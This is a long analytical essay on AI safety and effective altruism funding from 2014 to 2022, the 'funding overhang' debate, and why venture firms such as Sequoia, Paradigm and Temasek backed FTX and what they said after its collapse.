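| Year | AI safety grants |
|---|---|
| 2014 | none |
| 2015 | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million |
| 2018 | $4.3 million |
| 2019 | $63.8 million |
| 2020 | $19.6 million |
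| 2021 | $90.8 million |
| 2022 | $118.7 million |
| **Total** | **$348.2 million** |

All nine years together come to less than 1 per cent of what Todd thought donors had committed.

The table leaves out some of the early money. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already spending about $1.75 million a year between them in 2014, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. The 2015 figure is exactly what Open Philanthropy added to FLI's competition, so it leaves out Musk's much larger share. McAleese also left out Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI, which he valued at $665 million. At that headline value, the gift was almost twice the total of all the grants in the table.

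The big jumps from year to year are partly an effect of the accounting. McAleese counted each grant in full in the year the funder made it, so the 2017 total includes all of Open Philanthropy's three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Spreading that grant evenly over the three years would lower the 2017 total to $23.2 million and raise the 2018 total to $14.3 million, removing most of the apparent drop in 2018. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* instead counted money when organisations spent it, and forecast only $10.5 million for 2017.

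Funders also give to each other. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the income of the movement's Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, and the fund then made its own grants. McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's payments to the fund to avoid counting the same dollars twice.

He was least sure of the FTX money. He estimated that the Future Fund awarded $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022, but warned that it might not have paid all of it. He excluded later awards because many recipients had to return money they received shortly before the bankruptcy. Without the Future Fund, the 2022 total would be about $87 million, slightly less than in 2021, so all of the growth in 2022 came from Future Fund awards.

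### The "funding overhang"

Todd used the term "funding overhang" for having more money than the available people could use well. In his example, which used partly invented numbers, the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 members in 2015, and donors wanted to employ 30 per cent of the members at $100,000 each. Salaries would cost $75 million a year. If donors spent 2 per cent of their capital a year, which Todd thought they could do indefinitely, they would have $200 million, leaving $125 million unused. By 2021, the movement had $50 billion and 7,500 members, so salaries would cost $225 million of the $1 billion donors could spend, leaving $775 million unused.

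Roughly $21 billion remained after FTX failed, and with that figure the same calculation leaves about $190 million. On these assumptions, most of the overhang had come from FTX shares and high technology stock prices.

Todd concluded from the larger figure that, for the roles in shortest supply, such as grantmakers and people able to run large projects, one more suitable person was typically worth more than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than one giving $10 million. He called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, but thought it had also made additional donations less valuable. He encouraged people early in their careers to consider other options first.

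The new wealth changed how the movement spent money. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) recalled that in 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism rented a badly lit basement room in an estate agent's office, paid starting salaries of £15,000 and served baguettes and hummus for lunch daily. He had lent it £7,000, his entire savings, to pay its staff. By May 2022 he thought saving time was more useful than such frugality. He suggested that donors spend at least the annual return on their wealth, about $2 billion, and prefer projects that could absorb a lot of money, even if each dollar achieved somewhat less.

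MacAskill worried about this too. Someone who lives on rice and beans and gives money away is probably sincere, but someone who flies business class may be saving time for important work or may just want the comfort. He feared that a reputation for extravagance would drive away the people the movement most wanted, that members would come to believe whatever helped them get grants, and that mediocre projects would survive because money was too easy to find.

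Others had raised concerns earlier that spring. Longterm Wiki reproduces a forum complaint that the money was attracting "resume padders" and that people were forming online groups to game grant applications. It lists two other popular posts, one by Nathan Young about his anxiety over how much money there was, and one by George Rosenfeld about how free spending might damage the movement's image and thinking.

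MacAskill wanted more funders to counter distorted thinking, and he praised the Future Fund for letting many people recommend grants. Those people were all distributing one man's fortune, although applicants had more people to persuade. MacAskill warned that total funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", but he expected it to grow and argued that a lack of ambition might be the greater danger.

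By July 2022 some people thought the funding overhang had gone. Todd (2022), in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, argued that the term had always been misleading, because it implied that money beyond some correct amount was useless. He preferred to talk about the bar, meaning how cost-effective a project had to be to get funded. GiveWell's bar was 10 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers in around 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. Todd guessed that the bar for longtermist projects had fallen much further, from 10 units to 2, and had since risen only to 3.

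*What I mean by "funding overhang"* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) defended the term. It described one stream of people willing to do projects and another of money to pay for them. If people are scarce, more money hardly increases the work done this year, but donors can save it for later. In his reply to Todd, Cotton-Barratt described some key longtermist work as "barely funding constrained at all".

Vaidehi Agarwalla complained that 80,000 Hours often popularised an idea and later told people they had taken it too far. Todd replied that the phrase "funding overhang" had probably not led people to choose the wrong career, but he agreed about the general pattern and called earning to give the earliest and most damaging example of it. Four months later, as FTX was failing, a commenter called Jacy regretted the "too much money" talk and thought that many people's plans made sense for a movement with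 more than $30 billion, but not for one with less than $5 billion.

### How many technology billionaires took part

Most of the money came from two technology fortunes, and most technology billionaires made no contribution that anyone can trace. MacAskill counted around ten Giving Pledge signatories who were at least somewhat sympathetic to effective altruism or longtermism, about one in twenty of the more than 200 individuals and couples who had signed by then. Some of the ten may have made their money outside technology. Forbes listed several hundred technology billionaires worldwide at the time, many of whom had not signed the pledge.

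The share is similar in dollars. Todd estimated that all signatories had pledged about $600 billion. The $39 billion he expected from Moskovitz, Tuna and the FTX founders was equal to 6.5 per cent of that.

Even on a generous count, few technology and cryptocurrency founders are known to have given to effective altruism or AI risk research. They are Moskovitz, Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Buterin, McCaleb, Bankman-Fried, Delo and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who donated to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Tallinn is Estonian and was not quite a billionaire, with about $900 million by McAleese's estimate, and Bankman-Fried ran FTX from the Bahamas. Anonymous donors such as MIRI's Ethereum investors would lengthen the list, but hardly enough to show that Silicon Valley as a whole backed either cause. AI safety did not need such broad support, because the field was so small that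 a single rich donor could pay for most of it.

In 2022 MacAskill expected many more donors to follow. He had once wondered whether Moskovitz and Tuna were a fluke, but Bankman-Fried's success helped persuade him otherwise. He also knew of another person earning to give who was worth over $1 billion, and Todd had heard of a new donor planning to give about $100 million a year to longtermist causes. MacAskill and Todd didn't name these people, and neither prospect had become a publicly known donor on Moskovitz and Tuna's scale by the time FTX failed.

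## Why venture firms backed Bankman-Fried and what altruism had to do with it

Most of the money that effective altruists expected from Bankman-Fried existed only as the estimated value of his FTX shares, and venture investors had set that value. In their emails, court testimony and public remarks, these investors made it fairly clear what attracted them to FTX, and they hardly mentioned his plan to give away his fortune. It is harder to tell whether that plan led them to trust him too much.

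### The funding rounds of 2021 and January 2022

FTX had already looked for investors in February 2020. The Block's *FTX pitch deck projections not backed by ‘viable assumptions,’ legal expert says* (2022) reports that it wanted up to $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. A valuation is the price a deal implies for the whole company, so paying $10 million for 1 per cent values it at $1 billion. It is unclear what came of this attempt. In its July 2021 round, FTX raised 18 times as much at 18 times the valuation.

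| Announced | Company | Raised | Valuation | Investors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2021 | FTX | $900 million | $18 billion | Paradigm, Sequoia Capital, SoftBank, Thoma Bravo, Ribbit Capital, Coinbase Ventures |
| January 2022 | FTX US, the group's American exchange | $400 million | $8 billion | Paradigm, Temasek, SoftBank, Multicoin Capital |
| 31 January 2022 | FTX | $400 million | $32 billion | Temasek, Paradigm, SoftBank, Tiger Global, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan |

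According to FTX (2021), more than 60 investors took part in the July round. FTX announced that the round raised $900 million, and Ossinger (2021) reported the same figure the next day. Fisher writes in his article for Sequoia that it raised a billion dollars, but he was probably rounding up. According to FTX (2022), everyone who invested in FTX in January 2022 also invested in FTX US.

In October 2021, between these rounds, 69 investors put another $420.69 million into FTX. The numbers are internet jokes about sex and cannabis, and Fortune (2022) calls this the "meme round". About 70 per cent of the money, $300 million, reportedly went to Bankman-Fried rather than the company because he was selling his own shares.

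The four rounds raised about $2.1 billion in total. Bankman-Fried said in Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Raises Another $400 Million With Eye to M&A* that FTX was already profitable and that he expected to use the January money to buy other companies, such as payments businesses.

### How Sequoia chose FTX

Fisher's article describes step by step how Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful venture firms in Silicon Valley, decided to back Bankman-Fried. Alfred Lin, a senior partner with a background in statistics, began by asking what people used cryptocurrency for. He told Fisher that it might eventually replace money or decentralise the web, but that "all those things are not true today". People did trade it, so he thought an exchange would make more money than any other cryptocurrency business.

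His colleague Michelle Bailhe spent months meeting the founders of exchanges and mapping the market. Some exchanges had trouble with regulators and others had already sold shares to the public, but FTX had neither problem. Bankman-Fried had also been a professional trader, the kind of customer FTX wanted. Bailhe believed he would get FTX into the American market "not by asking forgiveness, but by asking permission", and Fisher took it as a good sign that both of Bankman-Fried's parents were lawyers.

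Sequoia had never approached Bankman-Fried, because Bailhe assumed that FTX made too much money to need investors. When she and Lin learned in the summer of 2021 that FTX was raising money, they hurriedly arranged a video call between him and the partners for 4 p.m. on a Friday in July. Bailhe told her colleagues to cancel their other plans.

Lin's last question was about FTX's long-term vision. Bankman-Fried replied that he wanted people to be able to do anything they liked with their next dollar inside FTX, such as buy bitcoin, send money to a friend abroad or buy a banana. The partners started messaging each other. One wrote, "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER," another wrote, "I am a 10 out of 10," and a third wrote, "YES!!!" Ramnik Arora, FTX's head of product, was sitting ten feet from Bankman-Fried and discovered that Bankman-Fried had been playing a video game throughout the call.

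The partners were responding to a plan for an all-purpose financial app. Fisher attributes their excitement to its potential market, which was everyone on Earth. None of the reasons he quotes from Lin or Bailhe concerns charity. This omission is more significant than it would be in an ordinary business article, because Fisher was writing about Bankman-Fried's altruism and would have had good reason to quote a partner moved by it.

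In January 2023, two months after FTX failed, Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital recalled that Bankman-Fried had seemed very smart and had answered questions "very logically and very succinctly" (*Sequoia Capital's Alfred Lin in his first public interview*).

Fisher's account also suggests that Sequoia decided quickly. FTX announced the completed round on 20 July. If Fisher has the month right, the call took place on 2, 9 or 16 July, so Sequoia had at most 18 days between meeting Bankman-Fried and the announcement. The firm later called its checks "rigorous". Bailhe's research on the market as a whole may have been rigorous, but it could hardly have covered the internal accounts of a company she had never contacted.

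FTX also reportedly left Alameda out of a corporate structure chart it gave Sequoia, although Bankman-Fried owned 90 per cent of the trading firm, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Venture Backers Look to Deflect Crypto Diligence Scrutiny*.

The Block reports that Sequoia invested $213.5 million in total. Vice's *Sam Bankman-Fried Was Supposed to Be Different. He Wasn't* gives $150 million, but that figure comes from a letter to the limited partners of a single Sequoia fund and probably leaves out money from the firm's other funds. Vice also writes that Sequoia led the round that valued FTX at $32 billion, but FTX's announcement does not list Sequoia among the main investors in that round, and Fortune (2022) dates the firm's investment to July 2021.

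### Paradigm saw the danger and invested anyway

Paradigm, a cryptocurrency venture firm, invested about $278 million in FTX and FTX US. Its reasons are better documented than Sequoia's because prosecutors used its emails at Bankman-Fried's trial and its co-founder Matt Huang testified there on 5 October 2023. Huang said that FTX had gained market share unusually fast for a new exchange (Fortune, 2023).

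*Behind the scenes of week 2 of Sam Bankman-Fried's trial* (Mathews, 2023) reproduces an email from April 2021 in which Huang told Bankman-Fried that a valuation above $20 billion was "mismatched with the scale of the current business". Huang proposed about $10 billion, from a group of prestigious investors. Bankman-Fried complained of a rumour that FTX would accept $12 billion, which he blamed on Huang's conversations with other venture firms. He said lots of other investors were happy with $20 billion and that at $12 billion "we would rather just not raise". Huang tried to calm him by saying "everyone loves you", according to Fortune (2023).

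Three months later Paradigm accepted a valuation of $18 billion. At that price, $100 million bought 0.56 per cent of FTX, rather than the 1 per cent it would have bought at Huang's price. Paradigm invested again in January, at a valuation of $32 billion.

Huang's colleague Arjun Balaji wrote in one email that Paradigm was interested in FTX because of its long-term potential and "the positive impact it can have", according to Tech Emails, a site that publishes correspondence from court cases. He was talking about what the business might achieve, and he added that the same went for a partnership with "anyone, really", so this was Paradigm's usual reason for investing and had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried's philanthropy.

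Balaji then listed Paradigm's worries, beginning with governance. Bankman-Fried effectively owned and controlled FTX, and Balaji feared that value could leak from it to Alameda or through FTT, a token FTX had created. Bankman-Fried owned a little over half of FTX but 90 per cent of Alameda. Every dollar that moved from the exchange to the trading firm therefore made him richer, while Paradigm, which had no shares in Alameda, lost its share of that dollar.

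Huang also worried that Alameda could see other customers' orders and trade ahead of them. Bankman-Fried told him that Alameda got no special treatment on the exchange, according to The Block. This was false. Gary Wang, who had built the exchange with Bankman-Fried, testified that its code allowed Alameda "unlimited withdrawals," Blockworks reported.

One of Alameda's privileges was an exemption from FTX's "liquidation engine", the software that closed a customer's losing trades while the customer still had money left. If someone deposits $100 and borrows $900 to buy $1,000 of bitcoin, a 10 per cent fall in the price wipes out the deposit, so the exchange has to sell before that happens. If it doesn't, the exchange bears any further loss and may have only other customers' money to cover it. FTX had assured Paradigm that its engine was the best in the industry, but no one told Huang about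 the exemption.

Huang had also asked for a proper board of directors. He testified that Bankman-Fried "was resistant" and that Paradigm invested without one, according to Lee's (2023) running account of the hearing, *In SBF Trial Paradigm Investor Huang Says All $278 Million Lost*. He said that FTX's strengths and the size of the opportunity had outweighed his concerns, but that he would not have invested if he had known FTX was sending money from the funding round to Alameda.

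Paradigm had therefore identified almost exactly the weakness that destroyed FTX and asked about it, but it believed the false answer it received and gave up on the board that might have helped it check that answer.

### Why so few investors insisted on oversight

FTX's nominal board consisted of Bankman-Fried, an FTX executive and a lawyer based in Antigua and Barbuda, according to Fortune (2022). Bankman-Fried told the journalist Michael Lewis that he could not remember the names of the other two directors.

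None of FTX's well-known investors got a board seat. Beltran (2022) explains in *Leaked FTX documents offer clues* that FTX often raised money without a lead investor, the firm that normally buys the largest stake, negotiates the terms and joins the board. Each investor got only a small share. "You don't get a board seat for 2%," said an executive who had turned FTX down because its valuation made no sense to them.

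Investors also had an incentive to rely on each other. Arora told Lewis that in early 2021 the trading firm Jump offered to invest at a valuation of $4 billion. When Bankman-Fried asked for a valuation of $20 billion, Jump said it would be interested if others were. An investor who reasons this way takes the others' investment as evidence that they have checked the company, but some of them may be doing the same.

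Beltran reviewed two sets of the spreadsheets that Bankman-Fried sent to potential investors. The spreadsheets were disorganised, some labels were inaccurate, and it was unclear how FTX valued its tokens or debts. But they showed revenue growing by 6,600 per cent in two years. Executives told her that greed and the fear of missing out had driven firms to invest.

FTX had also set very short deadlines in 2020. George Morris, a lawyer who examined the February slides for The Block, noted that they included user data up to 6 February and listed the 20th as the deadline for offers and the 28th as the closing date for the round. He thought this left little chance for serious checks. FTX also forecast a payroll of only $7.65 million for 2022. Morris doubted this would pay even 100 employees, and FTX ended up with about 300.

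This haste was common in the industry. Amy Wu, who ran FTX's venture fund, said that during the boom investors often signed preliminary agreements within 24 hours. Firms rushing to buy shares in every promising cryptocurrency company had little time to examine any of them, regardless of what the founders planned to do with the profits.

Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, took much longer than Sequoia. It said it spent eight months on its checks and reviewed audited accounts that showed FTX was profitable. It then invested $275 million for a stake of less than 1 per cent, and lost it all. More time might not have saved Sequoia either, because the danger was in FTX's dealings with Alameda, and Bankman-Fried was lying about them.

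Carpenter (2022) called venture capital "more of an enabler than a victim" of FTX. The firms were both, because Bankman-Fried deceived them about Alameda, but they chose to invest knowing that he had almost complete control and that they had no seat on the board.

### Sequoia's profile of an altruist

On 22 September 2022, 14 months after its investment, Sequoia published the article it had commissioned from Fisher, "Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex—And Maybe You Should Too", on its website. Fisher, who writes about the lives of people in technology, had spent a week at FTX's offices in the Bahamas that spring.

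The partners did not give altruism as a reason for investing, but it is the main subject of the article. In *EA, FTX, and SBF*, the economist Paul Romer counts seven uses of the phrase "effective altruism" in the article and another 34 of the abbreviation "EA". "The FTX competitive advantage? Ethical behavior," Fisher wrote, calling Bankman-Fried an "ethical maximalist" in an industry full of "ethical minimalists". He concluded that he would trust Bankman-Fried with his money over a typical libertarian from the cryptocurrency business.

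Part of his evidence was how FTX made deals. The company's lawyer, Can Sun, told him that Bankman-Fried agreed many deals on a handshake and that 99 times out of 100 the terms favoured the other side. Sun explained this as a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. FTX cooperated first, and if the other side cheated, FTX had learned early whom to avoid. This is sensible with business partners who can see what FTX does and respond, but it offers much less protection to depositors, who could not see what FTX was doing with their money.

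Fisher also mistook Bankman-Fried's altruism, which was evidence of how he might spend a fortune, for a reason to trust him with other people's savings. Yet Fisher reported that Bankman-Fried accepted no limit on following utilitarianism to its logical conclusion. That should have worried anyone with money on the exchange, because a utilitarian with no other rules will keep a promise only when keeping it seems likely to do more good than breaking it. According to Mathews, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified in 2023 that rules like "don't lie" or "don't steal" had no place in Bankman-Fried's moral system.

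Romer suspects the article was meant to reassure potential investors, because FTX was desperately short of cash when Sequoia published it. The timing fits Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried was trying to get the crown prince of Saudi Arabia to invest that autumn. But Fisher had done his reporting months earlier, and there is no evidence that Sequoia knew about the shortage. Lin said even after working with Bankman-Fried for a year and a half, "I still didn't see it".

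A simpler explanation is that Sequoia was advertising. It published the article under the slogan "We help the daring build legendary companies", which is aimed at founders looking for an investor. Whether or not FTX needed cash, a flattering profile would promote it to customers and show other founders how Sequoia would treat them. A billionaire who wants to save the world also makes a better story for such a profile than a well-run exchange does.

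### Attraction, false reassurance or publicity

There is little evidence that altruism drew venture firms to FTX. It had drawn the first money to Alameda, whose early lenders were effective altruists, but the firms that invested in FTX in 2021 and 2022 talked about growth, trading skill, regulation and the size of the market. They had no financial reason to care about Bankman-Fried's donations, because FTX gave its foundation only 1 per cent of its net fees and his other gifts were to come from Alameda's profits and his own fortune.

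His altruism may have appealed to them indirectly, through his appetite for risk. Most founders care less about making more money after their first billion, but he told Fisher that even a trillion dollars would not exhaust the good he could do. Venture firms like such ambition because they own shares in many companies and rely on a few huge successes. A firm that puts $10 million into each of 20 companies can lose everything on 19 of them and still more than double its money if the last returns $500 million. It can therefore tolerate a founder who would rather go bust than settle for moderate success, but a customer with savings on his exchange cannot. Bailhe took seriously the idea that he might become a trillionaire, but neither she nor Huang is on record linking his ambition to charity.

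Publicity explains Sequoia's September 2022 article much better than it explains Bankman-Fried's altruism. The article put altruism at the centre of his story more than a year after the firm had invested for other reasons. FTX also had commercial uses for his altruism. Fisher writes that the company wanted to be "the respectable face of crypto" and needed money for advertising, sponsorship and "a charitable wing" to achieve this. FTX and Sequoia could exploit his altruism for publicity, but he had been donating since his years at Jane Street, long before he had a venture investor or a brand to promote.

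The hardest question is whether Bankman-Fried's altruism made investors less cautious. Fisher's example shows that it could. After a week with Bankman-Fried, Fisher was sure that he was "actually as selfless as he claims to be", and went straight on to recommend him as a banker. But Fisher wrote this after Sequoia had invested, and he was not deciding what to do with its money. Before the bankruptcy, someone in the industry told Beltran that Bankman-Fried was "one of the good ones", which may have meant that he was generous, or only that he seemed honest by the low standards of cryptocurrency.

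At least one potential investor wanted an opinion of Bankman-Fried's character. *Book review: Going Infinite* recounts that Lewis first met him because an investor friend had asked Lewis to do some due diligence. This does not show that Bankman-Fried's charity affected the assessment of him.

Paradigm's decision to believe Bankman-Fried about Alameda is the clearest place to look for such an effect. Huang knew that the arrangement was risky and had little more than Bankman-Fried's word that it was fair. A reputation for selflessness could have made that word more convincing. In Lee's account of the testimony, neither the prosecution nor the defence asked Huang about that reputation. Fast growth and competition from other investors are enough to explain why Paradigm went ahead, but they do not rule out that the reputation also helped.

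Bankman-Fried's altruism may also have reassured investors by improving his standing with regulators in Washington. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, told Vice that people saw him as "the responsible, brilliant crypto billionaire", and that this mystique gave him credibility when he argued for special treatment from regulators. Bailhe liked FTX partly because she expected it to get on well with regulators. If his reputation for generosity helped with that, it made FTX look like a safer investment even to people who never thought about charity. This is plausible, but no one at Sequoia has said it was part of the firm's reasoning.

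Sequoia, Paradigm and Temasek supplied about $767 million, a little over a third of what FTX and FTX US raised in these rounds. Much less is public about why the other investors, including large ones such as SoftBank and Tiger Global, took part. Their internal memos might show that some partner dismissed a concern because Bankman-Fried was giving everything to charity. On the present evidence, altruism was at most a minor reason for the investments. It may have made investors less cautious, but that is unproven.

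## What investors disowned in November and December 2022

FTX went bankrupt nine days after the first damaging press report, and its investors had to explain to their own backers why they had trusted Bankman-Fried. They gave up on the company, writing their shares down to zero. Several large investors also blamed Bankman-Fried, but they mostly stood by cryptocurrency or the technology behind it. None of their known statements from those weeks mentions effective altruism, the philosophy he claimed to follow.

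### The run on FTX

On 2 November 2022 a story on the news site CoinDesk raised the first serious doubts about FTX's finances. Customers rushed to withdraw their money over the following weekend. Mollman (2022) reports in *VC giant Sequoia writes down $214 million investment in FTX to zero* that many were reacting to a tweet in which the chief executive of Binance, a rival exchange, said he was selling his FTX-linked coins.

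An exchange can survive a run if it still has all its customers' deposits, but FTX had lent more than half of its customers' funds to Alameda, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Sam Bankman-Fried's altruism failed*. On Monday 7 November, Bankman-Fried said in a tweet he later deleted that FTX could cover all client holdings and did not invest client assets. FTX stopped withdrawals the next morning.

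Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX that Tuesday and backed out on Wednesday, citing its due diligence, news reports about mishandled customer funds and alleged investigations by American agencies. On Friday 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive.

### Sequoia's letter and the profile it removed

On 9 November, two days before the bankruptcy, Sequoia wrote to its limited partners that its FTX shares were worth nothing, and posted the letter on Twitter. The Block's *Sequoia says its investment in FTX is now worthless* (2022) reported that Sequoia had invested $213.5 million, with $150 million from its Global Growth Fund III and the rest from a separate fund.

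Sequoia used much of the letter to explain how little the loss would hurt the fund. The $150 million was less than 3 per cent of the money that investors had committed to the growth fund. The fund had also made about $7.5 billion in "realized and unrealized gains", 50 times the loss, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Investment Now Worth Zero, VC Giant Sequoia Says*. Realised gains come from shares a fund has sold, while unrealised gains are increases in the estimated value of shares it still owns, so Sequoia was reassuring its partners partly with estimates. FTX had looked like a large unrealised gain before Sequoia marked its investment down to zero, because its valuation rose from $18 billion when Sequoia invested to $32 billion six months later.

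Sequoia also defended its checks as "rigorous," noting that FTX had earned about $1 billion in revenue and more than $250 million in operating income in 2021. But Sequoia invested in July of that year, before the full-year figures existed. An exchange can also report a healthy profit while its customers' deposits are missing.

Sequoia blamed "a liquidity crunch" that had "created solvency risk". This wording suggests that a sudden shortage of cash had endangered a sound company, but FTX already owed more than it owned before the run exposed the shortfall. Sequoia may not have known that on 9 November. It warned, in a passage quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto VCs Reckon With Failing FTX Investments*, that the full extent of the risk was still unknown.

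The passages these news outlets quoted contain no apology and no mention of Bankman-Fried, Alameda, Sequoia's lack of a board seat or effective altruism. Alameda is the most important omission, because Sequoia later said it had asked about the trading firm several times.

The next morning Sequoia removed Fisher's profile of Bankman-Fried from its website, seven weeks after publishing it. Sequoia Capital (2022) replaced it with a note that gave these dates but no reason. Since the article celebrated Bankman-Fried's altruism, removing it is the closest any of these investors came to disowning that altruism in public. But Sequoia could have wanted the article gone without changing its mind about effective altruism, because Fisher had recommended trusting Bankman-Fried with money and FTX's customers could no longer withdraw theirs.

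### How Sequoia's explanation changed

Sequoia's partners apologised to their investors in a conference call on 22 November. According to people familiar with the call, quoted in Bloomberg's *Sequoia Capital regrets backing FTX but defends vetting process*, the partners defended their vetting but disclosed that the financial statements they had reviewed in 2021 were unaudited. They also said they had asked repeatedly about FTX's relationship with Alameda. As recently as May 2022, Sequoia had been assured that the two were separate and that FTX's funds did not finance Alameda. The partners now believed that FTX had misled them. One suggested that Sequoia might push its start-ups to use a Big Four accounting firm in future.

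In two weeks, Sequoia had gone from blaming a cash shortage to alleging deception. Alfred Lin, who had led the investment, repeated the allegation in January 2023. He also defended the size of the investment, comparing it to losing $15 million from a $630 million fund, PYMNTS reported. After a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, Lin wrote that Sequoia had reviewed its due diligence and its 18-month relationship with him right after the collapse, and had concluded "that we had been deliberately misled and lied to" (quoted in Mathews, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried's guilty verdict should be a lesson for us all*).

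The verdict supports Lin's claim that Bankman-Fried deceived investors, but it does not show that Sequoia's checks were rigorous. Sequoia asked the right question about Alameda, but it asked the company with the most to gain from lying, and it had no audited accounts to check the answer against. Audited accounts might not have been enough either, since Temasek reviewed them and still lost its whole investment.

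Sequoia also wrote in its letter that it was "in the business of taking risk". That is a fair answer to limited partners, whose other investments can make up for a loss, but FTX's customers had not agreed to share the risk. Marc-Antoine Julliard, a cocoa trader who lost $100,000 on the exchange, testified that he had seen the involvement of big venture firms as "a vote of confidence". He assumed they would not invest hundreds of millions of dollars without checking the books.

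### What the other investors gave up

The investors in the table lost about $960 million between them, a little under half of the money FTX and FTX US had raised since July 2021.

| Investor | First known statement | Loss | On Bankman-Fried | On cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 9 November | $213.5 million | By 22 November, believed FTX had misled it | Briefed its investors on the sector |
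| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | 10 November | $95 million | Did not name him, but noted reports of possible fraud at FTX | Had wanted a small stake in an "emerging area" |
| SoftBank | 11 November | Just under $100 million | No reported comment | Did not fit its investment philosophy |
| Paradigm | By 12 November | $278 million | Regretted investing in him | Defended it |
| Temasek | 17 November | $275 million | Belief in him "misplaced" | Owned no coins directly, but still saw potential in blockchain |

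SoftBank came closest to distancing itself from cryptocurrency. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, presented its quarterly results on the day FTX went bankrupt. Bloomberg's *Son Bids Goodbye to Investor Calls as SoftBank Turns Defensive* reported him as saying that cryptocurrency made up only 1.3 per cent of the portfolio of SoftBank's investment arm, the Vision Fund, because it did not fit the firm's philosophy. This is hard to reconcile with SoftBank's participation in three FTX funding rounds. Goto added that losing the whole FTX stake would not be material. The Vision Fund had just reported a $7.2 billion loss, more than 70 times the size of the stake. A source close to SoftBank told Takenaka (2022) that the company would write the investment down to zero.

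Paradigm had the opposite problem, because cryptocurrency was its whole business. It had told its limited partners about the loss by 12 November, according to The Block's *Paradigm marks down FTX investment to zero* (2022). Three days later, Matt Huang expressed "deep regret" for backing a founder and company that "ultimately did not align with crypto's values". He argued that decentralised finance could solve the problems that had ruined FTX, because people trade through public software instead of handing their coins to a company, and so can see where the money is. Huang disowned Bankman-Fried to defend the industry, and judged him by the values of cryptocurrency rather than those of effective altruism.

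According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Huang also wrote that the revelations shocked Paradigm. They may well have, though emails shown at the trial revealed that Paradigm had worried before investing that money could leak from FTX to Alameda. The Block's *Paradigm founder feels 'deep regret' over FTX investment* gives Paradigm's loss as $290 million. The table's figure of $278 million comes from Ryan's *What the FTX Crash Means for VCs and Startups* and matches Huang's later testimony.

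Temasek gave the fullest explanation in its *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022), which combines its 17 November statement with its 26 November answers to further questions. Temasek had invested $210 million in FTX and $65 million in FTX US because it wanted a business that earned fees whichever coins people traded, with "no trading or balance sheet risk". An exchange can avoid these risks only if it does not use its customers' deposits. FTX lent them to Alameda, which exposed FTX to Alameda's trading losses.

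Temasek recalled seeing strengths in FTX's willingness to work with regulators, growing market share, loyal customers and technology, including the "liquidation engine" from which FTX had secretly exempted Alameda. It did not list charity among these strengths. Temasek had also asked about Alameda and received "contractually binding" assurances that satisfied it. An investor can sue over a false assurance, but winning is worth little if the company is bankrupt, because it has to repay customers and other creditors before shareholders.

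Temasek was unusually direct about its misjudgement of Bankman-Fried. It conceded that its belief in his "actions, judgment and leadership", formed by meeting him and talking to others, appeared to have been misplaced. It did not say what those people had told it. Some of them may have praised his generosity, so his reputation could have helped persuade Temasek.

Temasek and the Ontario pension plan also had to answer to the public. On 28 November Singapore's finance minister, Lawrence Wong, confirmed in reply to a member of parliament that Temasek, the state investor, had lost 0.09 per cent of its portfolio (Ministry of Finance, *Value of Temasek Holdings' Investments in FTX and its Subsidiaries*, 2022). The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had lost less than 0.05 per cent of its net assets. In its *Ontario Teachers' statement on FTX*, the plan described its checks as "robust" and noted that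 outside advisers had helped with them.

Critics replied that the investors should have joined FTX's board. Fortune's *Tech venture capital fueled FTX's rise* (2022) argued that directors from venture firms could plausibly have discovered the loans to Alameda. Temasek answered that its stake of about 1 per cent did not entitle it to a seat, and that nobody investigates a company as thoroughly for a small stake as for a controlling one. This defence is reasonable for each investor separately but weaker for all of them together, because dozens of small shareholders could have asked for one independent director to represent them.

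### Musk, Cuban and Moskovitz

On 12 November, Musk recalled that his "bullshit meter was redlining" during a half-hour conversation with Bankman-Fried about Twitter. He had concluded that Bankman-Fried "does not have capital" and would not come through (Mollman, 2022, *Elon Musk and Mark Cuban are letting loose on FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried*).

Semafor contrasted this with the friendly text in which Musk invited Bankman-Fried to keep his $100 million of Twitter stock. But the two are compatible, because Bankman-Fried could keep the shares without finding new cash. Musk's messages from that April also confirm that he doubted Bankman-Fried's wealth at the time, though not that he suspected fraud.

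On 15 November Hetzner (2022) reported that Musk was promoting a conspiracy theory that FTX had laundered money for the Democratic Party, to which Bankman-Fried was a leading donor. By 5 December Musk was backing a call to send Bankman-Fried to jail (Taylor, 2022). In his remarks about his "bullshit meter", Musk attacked Bankman-Fried but did not mention effective altruism or MacAskill. MacAskill had vouched for Bankman-Fried, and Musk had endorsed MacAskill's philosophy three months earlier.

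Mark Cuban, a technology billionaire who had invested in cryptocurrency companies, blamed greed. He tweeted that the recent failures "have not been crypto blowups, they have been banking blow-ups". He compared them to the subprime mortgage crisis and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, in which firms also lent carelessly and overvalued collateral. The comparison has some merit, but it also suited Cuban, who was facing a lawsuit that accused him of misleading people into opening accounts at Voyager, another failed cryptocurrency platform.

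Only Moskovitz, effective altruism's largest donor, addressed the philosophy directly. He tweeted that it had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalization" for it, and added, "Either is bad." Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) quoted him on 14 November.

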